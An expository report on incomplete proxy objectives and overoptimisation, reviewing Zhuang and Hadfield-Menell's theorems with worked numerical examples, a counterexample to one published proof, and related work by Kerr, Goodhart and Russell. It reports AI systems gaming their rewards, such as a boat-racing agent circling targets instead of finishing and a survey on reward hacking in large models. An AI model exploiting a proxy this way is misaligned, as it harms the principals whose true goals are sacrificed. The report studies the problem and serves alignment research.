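# Incomplete proxy objectives: when optimising part of what a principal wants makes the whole worse

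## What is an incomplete proxy, and why do principals use one?

An incomplete proxy is an objective that covers only some of the things the principal cares about. Schools that want educated pupils try to raise test scores, and governments that want welfare try to raise GDP. The same thing happens in artificial intelligence whenever a designer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a score that a learning system tries to increase. The designer cares about many things, some of them hard to quantify, but the system pursues only what the function scores. Economists, management scholars and AI researchers have all studied the consequences, mostly under different names.

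*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, describes a university department that wants good research and rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish. At first, this improves the research as well as raising the count. But working hours are limited, and staff rewarded only for the count stop caring how original or significant their papers are. They end up sending journals many versions of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

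The department here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something else acts. The *agent* is whoever or whatever acts on the objective, which is the staff in this case and a trained system in the AI case. An *attribute* is a feature of the world that the principal cares about and that a number can describe, such as how many papers appear or how original they are. Other things equal, more of an attribute is better. *True utility* is the function of all the attributes that gives a whole state of affairs its value to the principal. The *proxy* is the objective the agent actually optimises. It is incomplete when it depends on only some of the attributes in true utility, and the ones it leaves out are the *unmentioned attributes*. If the department rewards only the paper count, originality and significance are unmentioned.

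Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021; first published 2020) model these ideas mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility U depends on all L numbers, while the proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. A *resource constraint*, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s, determines which combinations of attributes can occur together. Each attribute also has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. U, C and the proxy are all continuous, and each strictly increases with every attribute it depends on, so raising any attribute benefits the principal but uses up some of the resource. The model assumes only that the agent raises the proxy as far as the constraint permits, by a route the principal cannot predict, and that the agent is linked to true utility only through the proxy.

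As an example with invented numbers, suppose the department cares about two attributes, paper count and originality, each with a minimum score of 0. True utility is the sum of the two scores, and the proxy is the paper count alone. The staff time needed is the sum of the squares of the scores, and the department has 100 units of it, so each further point on an attribute takes more time than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of this form in one of their examples.

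| Stage | Paper count (proxy) | Originality | Staff time used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 3 | 8 | 73 | 11 |
| Spare time has gone into papers | 6 | 8 | 100 | 14 |
| True utility at its peak | 7.07 | 7.07 | 100 | 14.14 |
| Papers crowd out originality | 9 | 4.36 | 100 | 13.36 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Until the paper count reaches 6, the staff use idle hours and the department loses nothing. After that, every further paper takes hours away from originality. True utility still rises for a short while, then starts to fall. Optimising the proxy past that point is *overoptimisation*. Here it leaves the department worse off than before it offered any reward, although its measure improved at every step. This result depends on the starting point. If the department had begun with 3 for papers and 3 for originality, the same reward, pushed to the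 same extreme, would have raised true utility from 6 to 10.

### Why principals leave attributes out

In Neth's model, true utility can represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value of any complexity, and nobody has to be able to write it down. Neth presumes that it is too complicated to use for making decisions, so principals rely on a proxy they can use. For example, an administrator can count papers in an afternoon, but judging their originality requires experts and sometimes takes years.

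Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the same pressure on the designers of a content recommendation system, who care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure. Measuring engagement quality and diversity takes money and effort, and measuring well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) see this as general practice, with designers settling for a reward that is easier to measure or optimise than the true one.

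The cost of measurement is only one reason principals use incomplete proxies. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes a longer list of reasons from the economics and law of contracts. The ideal in that literature is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this ideal. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

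Sometimes a contract omits a case because the drafter did not think of it, which economists attribute to bounded rationality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's AI example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points. The designers did not anticipate that the system could score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. In other cases the drafter could think of more contingencies but decides that the effort is not worth it, just as a designer may stop adding terms to a reward. Some terms cannot go into a contract at all, because nobody can observe the relevant fact or because a court could not verify it at reasonable cost. The AI counterpart is a reward that engineers do not yet know how to make a system learn from. A department that wanted to reward papers people will still read in thirty years would face this problem, because nobody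 can observe which papers those are when salaries are due.

The principal's options depend on which of these three causes applies. If they know that the reward omits originality, they can at least monitor it, which they can't do if they never thought of it.

Other gaps are intentional. Parties to a contract may leave a term open because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later, or because they trust a court to fill it in. AI designers may similarly plan to revise a reward as they learn more. Contracting parties also leave things out for strategic reasons, such as protecting private information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that strategic motives apply less obviously to AI, because designers do not bargain with machines over the reward.

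They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy, and the argument is more persuasive about why gaps between the reward and the principal's goal persist than about how much harm those gaps do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a computer program whose specification contains many requirements while the test suite checks only some of them. Simplifying an objective in this way can be harmless, and does not by itself prove that an AI system will exploit the difference, since a single score may rank the outcomes of a particular task perfectly well.

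### Omitted, misweighted and correlated quantities

A proxy can depart from true utility in at least three ways. It can leave attributes out, as the paper count does; Neth calls this a subset proxy. It can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. For example, if true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, the principal may use x + y. Finally, a correlated proxy tracks a quantity that the principal does not value, in the hope that it moves together with one that matters. A department that counts citations may be using a correlated proxy, if it wants citations only as a sign that the papers are good.

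Pan and colleagues classify errors in reward functions in a similar way, with examples from traffic control. A city makes a misweighting error if it wants short commutes and, to keep emissions down, gentle acceleration, but gives acceleration too little weight in the reward. An "ontological" error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed instead of commute time. In Neth's terms, that quantity is a correlated proxy. A "scope" error comes from measuring over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways pushes congestion onto local streets. Speed on local streets is then an unmentioned attribute, so a scope error is also an omission.

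Researchers sometimes classify the same proxy differently. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of an epidemic response, the true reward counts economic, health and political costs, and one proxy ignores the political cost. They classify that proxy as ontological, but under Neth's division it is an omission. The categories also overlap, since giving an attribute zero weight amounts to leaving it out. A real proxy can also contain more than one kind of error. A test suite may skip one requirement and judge another wrongly; *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* counts both as proxy error, but only the skipped requirement is an omission.

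From here on, this report is mainly about proxies that omit attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved their theorems about this kind of proxy, and Neth considers such proxies well worth studying because there is so much people cannot measure. He also points out that part of the mathematics extends to correlated proxies.

### From Kerr's essay to the theorems

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his classic 1975 management essay, observes that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often to the near exclusion of anything else. For example, society hopes that professors will not neglect their teaching, but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. A professor with limited time therefore acts rationally in favouring research, even at the students' expense. Neth's professors neglect originality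 rather than teaching, but they also spend their time on the attribute that earns the reward.

A large insurance company in the essay wanted to pay surgical claims accurately, and it judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much often kept quiet. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

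Kerr traces such cases to several causes. Managers like simple, countable standards, and some parts of a job are far more visible than others, which fits the reasons why proxies are incomplete. He also names hypocrisy, where the rewarder was getting the desired behaviour all along and only claimed to want something else. No proxy has failed in that case, because the outsider has misjudged the true utility.

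His evidence is a collection of cases, which cannot show how much of the behaviour the rewards produced. For example, he reports that court-appointed psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and that 570 of the 598 incapacity proceedings begun and completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Without a comparable county that paid the same fee for either finding, we cannot tell how much of this result was due to the fees and how much to the condition of the people who came before the court.

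Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a remark about monetary policy that led to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) later described the problem in terms of optimisation in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to a discussion on Edge.org. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The remark was part of a broader argument about advanced AI, summarised in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. His main concern was AI's ability to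 make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a utility function that may not match human values, rather than consciousness.

The extreme values arise because an unmentioned variable does not directly affect the objective. If lowering the variable frees something the objective rewards, the system gains by lowering it until it reaches a limit. Otherwise, the system has no incentive to change it, and Russell's "often" allows for that case.

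*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the simpler example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in the process. An objective that mentions one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about all the others, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. There is also some reason to expect such disruptions to be bad on average, because the status quo they upset may already reflect what people want. Both this argument and Russell's describe a tendency, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy without limit drives true utility below any given level, provided the things the proxy omits can fall low enough.

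Principals nevertheless have good reason to use proxies, because they tend to work at first. In the recommendation example, true utility rises before it levels off and falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in the training of current AI systems. Early on, outputs that earn a high proxy reward are also good. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. A principal who refused every incomplete proxy would give up the early gains too, and could hardly delegate anything.

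## What happens to attributes the agent is not rewarded for?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent that fully optimises its proxy diverts as many resources as it can from the attributes the proxy leaves out to the ones it includes. Whether this leaves the principal worse off depends partly on the initial state of the world and how much the proxy covers.

### The parts of the model

True utility U assigns a value to every list of L numbers, including lists that nobody could bring about, and increasing any attribute always raises U. Harmful quantities fit this rule if the modeller reverses them, for example by recording clean air instead of pollution. For a quantity that can be too high or too low, such as room temperature, the modeller would have to record how close it is to the ideal.

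Two reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, questioned how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the principal. One called the assumption of a continuous, strictly increasing U unjustified. The other doubted that a fixed list of numbers with a single total could express what people want from broad tasks, where preferences are often qualitative or rank only some of the options. Economists routinely use utility functions of this kind, but the model excludes principals who cannot say which of two states is better.

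The constraint function C measures how far a state exceeds the resource limit. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and every attribute is at or above its floor. Because C increases with each attribute, all L attributes compete for the same limited resource.

The principal chooses which attributes the proxy includes. The proxy can weight those attributes perfectly and still be incomplete because it omits others the principal cares about.

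The agent changes the world gradually. At each time t, a rate function f(t) gives the speed at which every attribute is rising or falling, and the state at time t is the starting state s⁰ plus all the changes so far:

s(t) = s⁰ + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

Every state along the path must be feasible, and in the long run the proxy must approach its supremum, the smallest number that no feasible state's proxy score exceeds. If there is no such number, the proxy must grow without bound. The proxy may dip along the way, because the second condition restricts only its long-run behaviour.

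Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell otherwise treat the agent as a black box, whose path the principal cannot predict. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, justifies this on the grounds that AI systems often act unpredictably, so a cautious principal may want to plan for the worst path the agent could take. Treating the agent as a black box also makes the results more general. If a loss occurs on every path that maximises the proxy, a designer cannot avoid it by switching to a different optimisation algorithm. However, because the model leaves the path open, we cannot use it to predict when the loss will come. As Neth points out, we would need further assumptions about the path to know how fast the agent approaches the limit.

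The model's agent could be a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to earn more reward, if it keeps improving its measured score for long enough. One reviewer objected that the model implicitly assumes a general AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers design systems for specific tasks and test them. However, the agent only needs to be able to affect the attributes in the model. For example, a recommendation system's rankings affect how varied a user's feed is, even though the system cannot change the quality of tap water.

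### A recommendation system with four attributes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, true utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only the first two attributes. At the start, the system ranks posts chronologically or at random, which leaves diversity and well-being high.

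The paper describes this starting state only in words, so the numbers in this example are invented. The attributes, in the order above, start at (1, 1, 7, 7), and each has a floor of 0. Their squares add up to exactly 100, so the system has no spare resource, and true utility is 16. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and the agent raises these two together while lowering the other two together.

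| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the principal gains from the exchange. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 takes 3 units of the resource, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. By the end, the exchange leaves the principal worse off: between the last two rows of the table, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86. A principal who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout, from 2 to 14.14.

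The path in the table is the best case for the principal, because no feasible state with the same proxy score has a higher true utility. A black-box agent may well do worse. For example, it could take mostly from diversity and arrive at (5, 5, 1, 7), where the proxy is again 10 but true utility is only 18. It could even waste the resource it frees and pass through (5, 5, 0, 0), where true utility is 10. The principal cannot predict which route the agent will take, but can predict that it will end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because every other feasible state has a lower proxy score.

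Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the designers reward. The same happens with the invented starting values, where rewarding any of the six possible pairs, with equal weights, leads to a true utility of 14.14. But true utility doesn't always rise first. If the designers reward diversity and well-being, which already stand at 7 each, any increase in the proxy lowers true utility. The early gain in the table was possible because the rewarded attributes began so low.

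The principal can gain if the proxy covers more attributes. When the designers reward three attributes equally, each of the three ends at 5.77 and the fourth at 0, for a true utility of 17.32. The principal started with 16, so they are better off than if they had never switched the agent on, even if the attribute at 0 is community well-being. The agent has still overoptimised, since it could have stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) with a true utility of 20.

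This gain depends on the weights. If the proxy covers the same three attributes but counts ad revenue ten times as heavily as each of the other two, the agent ends near (9.90, 0.99, 0.99, 0), and true utility drops to 11.88. The outcome also depends on the floors. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the original two-attribute proxy would end with ad revenue and engagement quality at 6.40 each and a true utility of 18.81, which is also above its starting value.

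### Theorem 1: unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

In all these cases, the attributes that the proxy omitted ended at their floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this to any continuous proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and strictly increases with each of them. If the state converges to a final state s\*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in s\*.

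The proof is by contradiction. The original version is a few lines long, and Neth fills in the steps. Suppose that the state converges to s\*, but some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor there.

1. The agent's path leads to the highest proxy score that any feasible state can have. Since the proxy is continuous, s\* must have that score.
2. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε, so small that k stays above its floor. The proxy does not depend on k, so its score is unchanged. The constraint function strictly increases with k, so C is now below 0 and some of the resource is free.
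3. Raise one of the mentioned attributes, j, by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ keeps C at or below 0, so the new state is feasible.
4. The proxy strictly increases with j, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s\*. But s\* was supposed to have the highest score of all. The supposition was therefore false, and k must be at its floor.

In the example, the agent can make the swap in steps 2 and 3 at (7, 7, 1, 1) by lowering diversity from 1 to 0.5. This frees 0.75 units of the resource, enough to raise ad revenue from 7 to 7.053. The proxy rises by 0.053 because it does not count the lost diversity, while true utility falls by about 0.45. The agent can make a similar swap in every state where diversity or well-being is above 0, so the proxy cannot be at its maximum in any of them.

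The theorem makes more precise Russell's remark that an optimiser will "often" set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. In the model, once the state converges, the missing attributes are always at their lowest values, because every attribute uses the shared resource. The idea was not new in 2020. The conference's meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which summarised the reviewers' opinions, praised the paper for formalising "accepted lore".

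The state does not have to converge. If each further unit of ad revenue used much less of the resource than the one before, revenue might grow forever, in which case the state would never settle and the theorem would not apply. The state can also keep moving for a less important reason. If the constraint limited the sum of the four attributes instead of the sum of their squares, then once diversity and well-being had reached 0, the agent could shift points back and forth between ad revenue and engagement quality forever without changing the proxy. The unmentioned attributes would still be at their floors.

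Even when the state converges, the theorem describes only the end of the process. In the example, an agent that stops at a proxy score of 10, about 70 per cent of the maximum, may leave diversity and well-being at 5 each.

### Why the theorem alone does not show harm

The proof uses only the proxy, the constraint and the floors, not true utility, so it holds whether the principal cares a great deal about the unmentioned attributes or hardly at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, writing that the result "may not even be suboptimal".

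Neth gives an example in which the principal loses nothing. Two attributes, x and y, have floors at 0 and can sum to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone, so the agent ends at x = 0 and y = 5. The unmentioned attribute is at its floor, as Theorem 1 requires, but true utility is 10, the highest value possible. Each unit the agent moves from x to y takes 1 from true utility and adds 2, no matter how much it has already moved. Moving resources from one attribute to another does harm only if the principal loses more utility from the first than it gains from the second.

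To conclude from Theorem 1 that the agent causes harm, we therefore also need the premise that it is bad for all the unmentioned attributes to be at their floors. If "bad" means worse than the starting state, this premise holds in the recommendation example for the two-attribute proxy but not for the equally weighted three-attribute one. If "bad" means worse than the best feasible state, it holds for both.

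Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase with the attributes the proxy includes. The theorem therefore also covers proxies that correlate with true utility. If the principal values only x but rewards y, and both draw on the same resource, the theorem is enough by itself to show that full optimisation of y pushes x to its floor, the worst possible outcome for the principal. For example, a department that cares only about the quality of its papers, but rewards citations, would end up with the lowest possible quality if every hour spent on winning citations came out of the time for research. This would happen even if citations had looked like a good measure because they correlated with quality.

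### Where the recommendation example departs from the assumptions

A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" without much discussion of the intuition behind them. The recommendation example supports this criticism, because its constraint only partly satisfies the assumption. The constraint uses a sum of squares, which increases with an attribute only while that attribute is not negative. Lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the resource, but lowering it from 0 to −1 uses that unit again.

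With floors at 0, this makes no difference, since no attribute can become negative. But suppose diversity and well-being could fall to −5. An agent rewarded for ad revenue and engagement quality would still stop at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), because pushing the other two below 0 would leave less of the resource for the attributes it is rewarded for. Diversity and well-being would therefore end up 5 points above their floors. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because a constraint that stops increasing below 0 breaks one of its assumptions.

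For the same reason, the example cannot show an unlimited loss. Lowering the floors below 0 changes nothing, and true utility under the two-attribute proxy still ends at 14.14. Even an agent trying to do as much damage as possible could not push true utility below −20, the value at (−5, −5, −5, −5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are therefore not quite right to explain the fall in true utility by saying that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, their main result. Under those conditions, true utility ends below any chosen level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The example does show a fall from 20 to 14.14, which leaves the principal worse off than at the start.

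In real systems, lowering an attribute can also stop freeing resources at some point. If users leave a platform once community well-being drops below a certain level, lowering it further shrinks the audience for advertisements instead of freeing more attention for them. A system rewarded only for ad revenue would then have a reason to keep well-being at that level, even though its objective omits well-being. Theorem 1 excludes such cases by assumption, so before applying it to a real system we have to ask whether the agent gains by lowering the omitted attribute as far as possible.

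Other constraints do meet the assumption everywhere. In another of Neth's examples, the attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Lowering beauty from 0 to −1 frees half a unit of the resource, and lowering it from −1 to −2 frees a quarter. Each further reduction frees less, but always some, so an agent rewarded only for happiness will keep lowering beauty until it reaches the floor.

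## When does optimising an incomplete proxy push utility below any level?

Theorem 1 does not determine how much true utility remains once the omitted attributes reach their minimum values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition on true utility and the resource constraint under which optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

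### What "u-costly" and "compact" mean

Optimisation is *u-costly*, for a given level u of true utility, if true utility ends at or below u on every path the agent could take. In the department example, rewarding the paper count leads to a true utility of 10 on every path, so it is 10-costly and 12-costly, but not 9-costly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a clause for paths on which the proxy repeatedly approaches its maximum and then falls away. On such a path, true utility must keep returning to u or lower, but it may rise in between. Neth excludes these paths and requires true utility to eventually stay at or below u.

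Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a similar, later definition in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call an agent's value function "η-catastrophic" if the expected value of the outcome to humans ends at or below η as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. They use probabilities over states instead of a single path, but they also require the harm to occur however the agent optimises.

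A state is acceptable at level u if it satisfies C(s) ≤ 0 and has a true utility of at least u. The *compactness condition* in Theorem 2 holds if, for every u, the acceptable states form a compact set, which means one that is closed and bounded. The set is always closed, meaning that it includes its own edge, because U and C are continuous. The condition therefore only requires the set to be bounded, which means that for every u, some finite box contains all the acceptable states. The box may have to grow as u falls.

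Neither the constraint nor a minimum level of utility would produce such a box alone, since the constraint lets every attribute fall without limit and the minimum lets every attribute rise without limit. The condition holds only if no attribute can rise or fall without limit while both requirements are met.

As Neth points out, the condition ignores the floors. A state with a diversity of −1,000 counts as acceptable if it satisfies the constraint and has enough utility, even if the diversity of a user's feed cannot drop below 0. This is deliberate, because the theorem is about what happens as a floor gets lower.

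### Theorem 2 and the order of its quantifiers

The compactness condition holds if and only if:

- for every level u,
- for every continuous proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and strictly increases with each of them,
- and for every attribute k that the proxy omits,
- there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

B depends on the level u, so a lower u may need a lower floor. If all the floors are finite, utility cannot go below its value in the state where every attribute is at its floor, so no single set of floors lets utility fall below every level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the agent's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is too strong when the floors are fixed. It would be right if an omitted attribute had no floor, because the proof would then apply to every level in the same run.

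Cross and colleagues summarise the theorem as giving conditions under which every proxy that misses an attribute is catastrophic. In their strict sense, a catastrophic value function drives human value to the lowest possible level. Read that way, their summary also goes further than the theorem, because an agent that raises the attributes it is rewarded for does not end with every attribute at its minimum.

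The theorem covers every omitted attribute, whereas Neth's restatement requires only that some omitted attribute have a suitable B. This matters to a principal who can protect some of the attributes, because under the original version any one omitted attribute with a low enough floor is enough to cause the loss, however high the other floors are.

### Why a low enough floor guarantees the loss

Suppose the compactness condition holds, and choose a level u, an incomplete proxy and an omitted attribute k. The following argument proves that optimisation is u-costly if the floor on k is low enough.

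1. If there are no acceptable states at level u, every feasible state has a utility below u and there is nothing left to prove.
2. Otherwise, the acceptable states form a closed and bounded set, so attribute k has a lowest value among them. Call it the *threshold floor*. Once k is below this value, no feasible arrangement of the other attributes can bring utility up to u. Suppose the actual floor of k is lower than the threshold.
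3. Now consider only the acceptable states that respect all the floors. If there are none, the proof is again complete. If there are some, one of them has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. Call this state s\*.
4. In s\*, attribute k is at or above the threshold, so it is above its floor. The agent can lower k slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, as in the proof of Theorem 1. This gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than s\*.
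5. The highest proxy score in the feasible region is therefore greater than the score of any acceptable state. An agent whose proxy approaches that maximum must at some point pass the score of s\* for good. From then on, its states are feasible but not acceptable, so their utility is below u.

Step 3 requires the set to be bounded. Otherwise s\* might not exist, because the agent could raise its proxy forever without leaving the acceptable states.

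Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require only that the floor of k be "sufficiently small", and they hold the floors of the other attributes fixed. We refine their proof by taking the threshold floor as B, so that B depends on neither the proxy nor the other floors.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers paraphrased Theorem 2 as something close to a truism, that unlimited movement can avoid ruining utility only if there is some way to move without limit and keep utility up. That is a fair summary of the compactness condition, but the theorem also needs step 4. The agent could stay among the acceptable states if it had no reason to leave them, and the proof shows that an incomplete proxy always gives it a reason.

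### The threshold floor in numbers

Neth's example of happiness, x, and beauty, y, satisfies the condition. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.32. If true utility is at least u, neither attribute can be below about u − 4.32, so the feasible states with at least that much utility fit in a box. At the best feasible state, both attributes are about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

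Suppose the principal rewards only happiness, so beauty ends at its floor. Neth calculates the result for a floor of 0, and the same method gives the results for lower floors.

| Floor of beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.248 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.320 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.322 | −5.68 |

For u = 0, the threshold floor is the lowest y at which the largest feasible x still makes x + y at least 0. Solving y + log₂(20 − 2ʸ) = 0 gives about −4.32, so true utility stays positive with a floor of 0 but ends below 0 with a floor of −5. For u = −5, the threshold is about −9.32. Happiness is almost at its limit at such low floors, so lowering the floor by another unit lowers final utility by almost one unit.

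A principal can also set u to their starting utility. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the starting utility is 6, and the threshold floor for u = 6 is exactly 2. Full optimisation therefore leaves the principal worse off than before if beauty can fall below 2, a drop of just over 1.

The proxy score barely rises during the worst part of the loss. When beauty falls from −5 to −10, happiness rises by about 0.002. With a floor of −10, an agent that stops once happiness reaches 4.25 has achieved 98 per cent of the highest possible proxy score, and if it has wasted nothing, true utility is still 4.21. Almost all of the damage comes in the last 2 per cent of the proxy score. Theorem 2 applies only to agents that maximise the proxy, so it does not guarantee harm from an agent that stops at 98 per cent.

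With more than two attributes, true utility can fall below u before the floor reaches the threshold. For example, adding a third attribute, knowledge (z), makes true utility x + y + z and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20. For u = 0, the threshold for beauty's floor is then about −6.64. If beauty's floor is −5 and knowledge's floor is 0, an agent rewarded only for happiness ends with a true utility of −0.75, although −5 is above the threshold. If the principal rewards happiness and knowledge equally, true utility ends at 1.64. The threshold is the floor below which even the best proxy that omits beauty cannot keep utility above u, so a worse proxy can fail at a higher floor.

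In the same example, protecting only some of the omitted attributes helps little. If the principal rewards happiness alone and beauty's floor drops to −10, true utility ends at about −5.75, even though knowledge never falls below 0.

### When the condition fails, some proxies are still ruinous

The other half of the theorem covers worlds where the compactness condition fails, such as Neth's linear example, with true utility x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility, so the acceptable states extend without bound in that direction.

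Rewarding y is safe here. If x has floor b, the agent ends at x = b and y = 5 − b, where true utility is 10 − b, so lower floors make the outcome better. If the agent is instead rewarded for x and y has floor b, it ends at y = b and x = 5 − b. True utility is then 5 + b, so lower floors make the outcome worse.

| Floor of the omitted attribute | True utility if y is the proxy | True utility if x is the proxy |
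|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | −5 |
| −100 | 110 | −95 |

A principal who learns that the condition fails therefore cannot conclude that their own proxy is harmless. The failure means only that a low enough floor is no longer guaranteed to make every incomplete proxy ruinous. To choose a harmless proxy in this example, the principal would have to know that y is worth twice as much as x per unit of resource, and then reward y.

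### A gap in the published proof of the converse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the converse by assuming that the condition fails and constructing a proxy that is not u-costly. If the acceptable states at some level u are unbounded, they contain a sequence along which some attribute rises or falls without limit. When the attribute rises, they use it alone as the proxy and move the agent through the sequence. Between consecutive states, the path passes through their "meet", which takes the lower of the two values for every attribute, so the path always satisfies the resource constraint. The proxy grows without limit, while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

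They check this path against the resource constraint but not against the floors. In the linear example, the path has to lower x forever. If x has a floor of −10, the agent stops at x = −10 and y = 15. The supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, contains the same argument with the same omission.

In the linear example this does no harm, since the agent still ends with a utility of 20. But with three attributes, the converse can be false if the other floors stay fixed, as they do in the forward half of the proof. The following counterexample is our own.

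Let the constraint be x + y + z ≤ 0, and let true utility be the sum of one term for each attribute. An attribute with value s contributes s² if s is positive and −1.5s² if it is negative. Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing, as the model requires. For any positive t, the state (−t, −t, 2t) uses exactly the available resource and has utility 4t² − 3t² = t². The acceptable states are therefore unbounded, so the compactness condition fails.

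The converse is false. It would require some proxy and some omitted attribute whose floor could be lowered indefinitely while utility stayed above a fixed level, and this example has none. Suppose that the principal rewards z and that y has a floor of 0. If x has a floor of −10, the agent ends at (−10, 0, 10), where utility is 100 − 150 = −50. If x has a floor of −100, utility ends at −5,000. Every other incomplete proxy leads to the same kind of loss. When only one attribute can fall without limit, lowering it to −t reduces utility by 1.5t², while the other two attributes can add only about t² between them. The principal gains only if two floors fall together. If x and y both have floors of −10, the agent ends at (−10, −10, 20), where utility is 100.

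The equivalence holds again if B has to work whatever the other floors are. The threshold floor already has this property, so the forward half needs no change. For the converse, take an unbounded sequence of acceptable states at level u, and suppose that attribute k falls without limit along it. Choose one state, make any single attribute other than k the proxy, and set the floors of the omitted attributes at their values in that state. An agent that starts at or above these floors can end with at least as much of the rewarded attribute as the chosen state has, and no less of anything else, so true utility is at least u. States further along the sequence give lower and lower floors for k with the same result, so no B works for a level just below u.

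If no attribute falls without limit along the sequence, at least one rises without limit while the others stay above fixed values. An agent rewarded for the rising attribute can hold the others at those values and raise its proxy forever without lowering true utility.

This version also avoids a smaller problem. For the case where an attribute falls without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a proxy on a sequence of states and then extend it to all states using Tietze's extension theorem. The theorem guarantees that the extended proxy is continuous, but not that it is strictly increasing, which Theorem 2 also requires.

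This does not affect the theorem's warning, which relies only on the condition being sufficient. The claim that the condition is also necessary needs correcting.

### Sensitivity and Proposition 1

It is hard to tell from U and C alone whether a box exists for every level of utility, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a test that uses the rates of change of U and C. They reason that overoptimisation occurs when trades that were once worthwhile become counterproductive. This can happen because each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the principal or takes more of the resource.

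They combine the two in the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute at the current state:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

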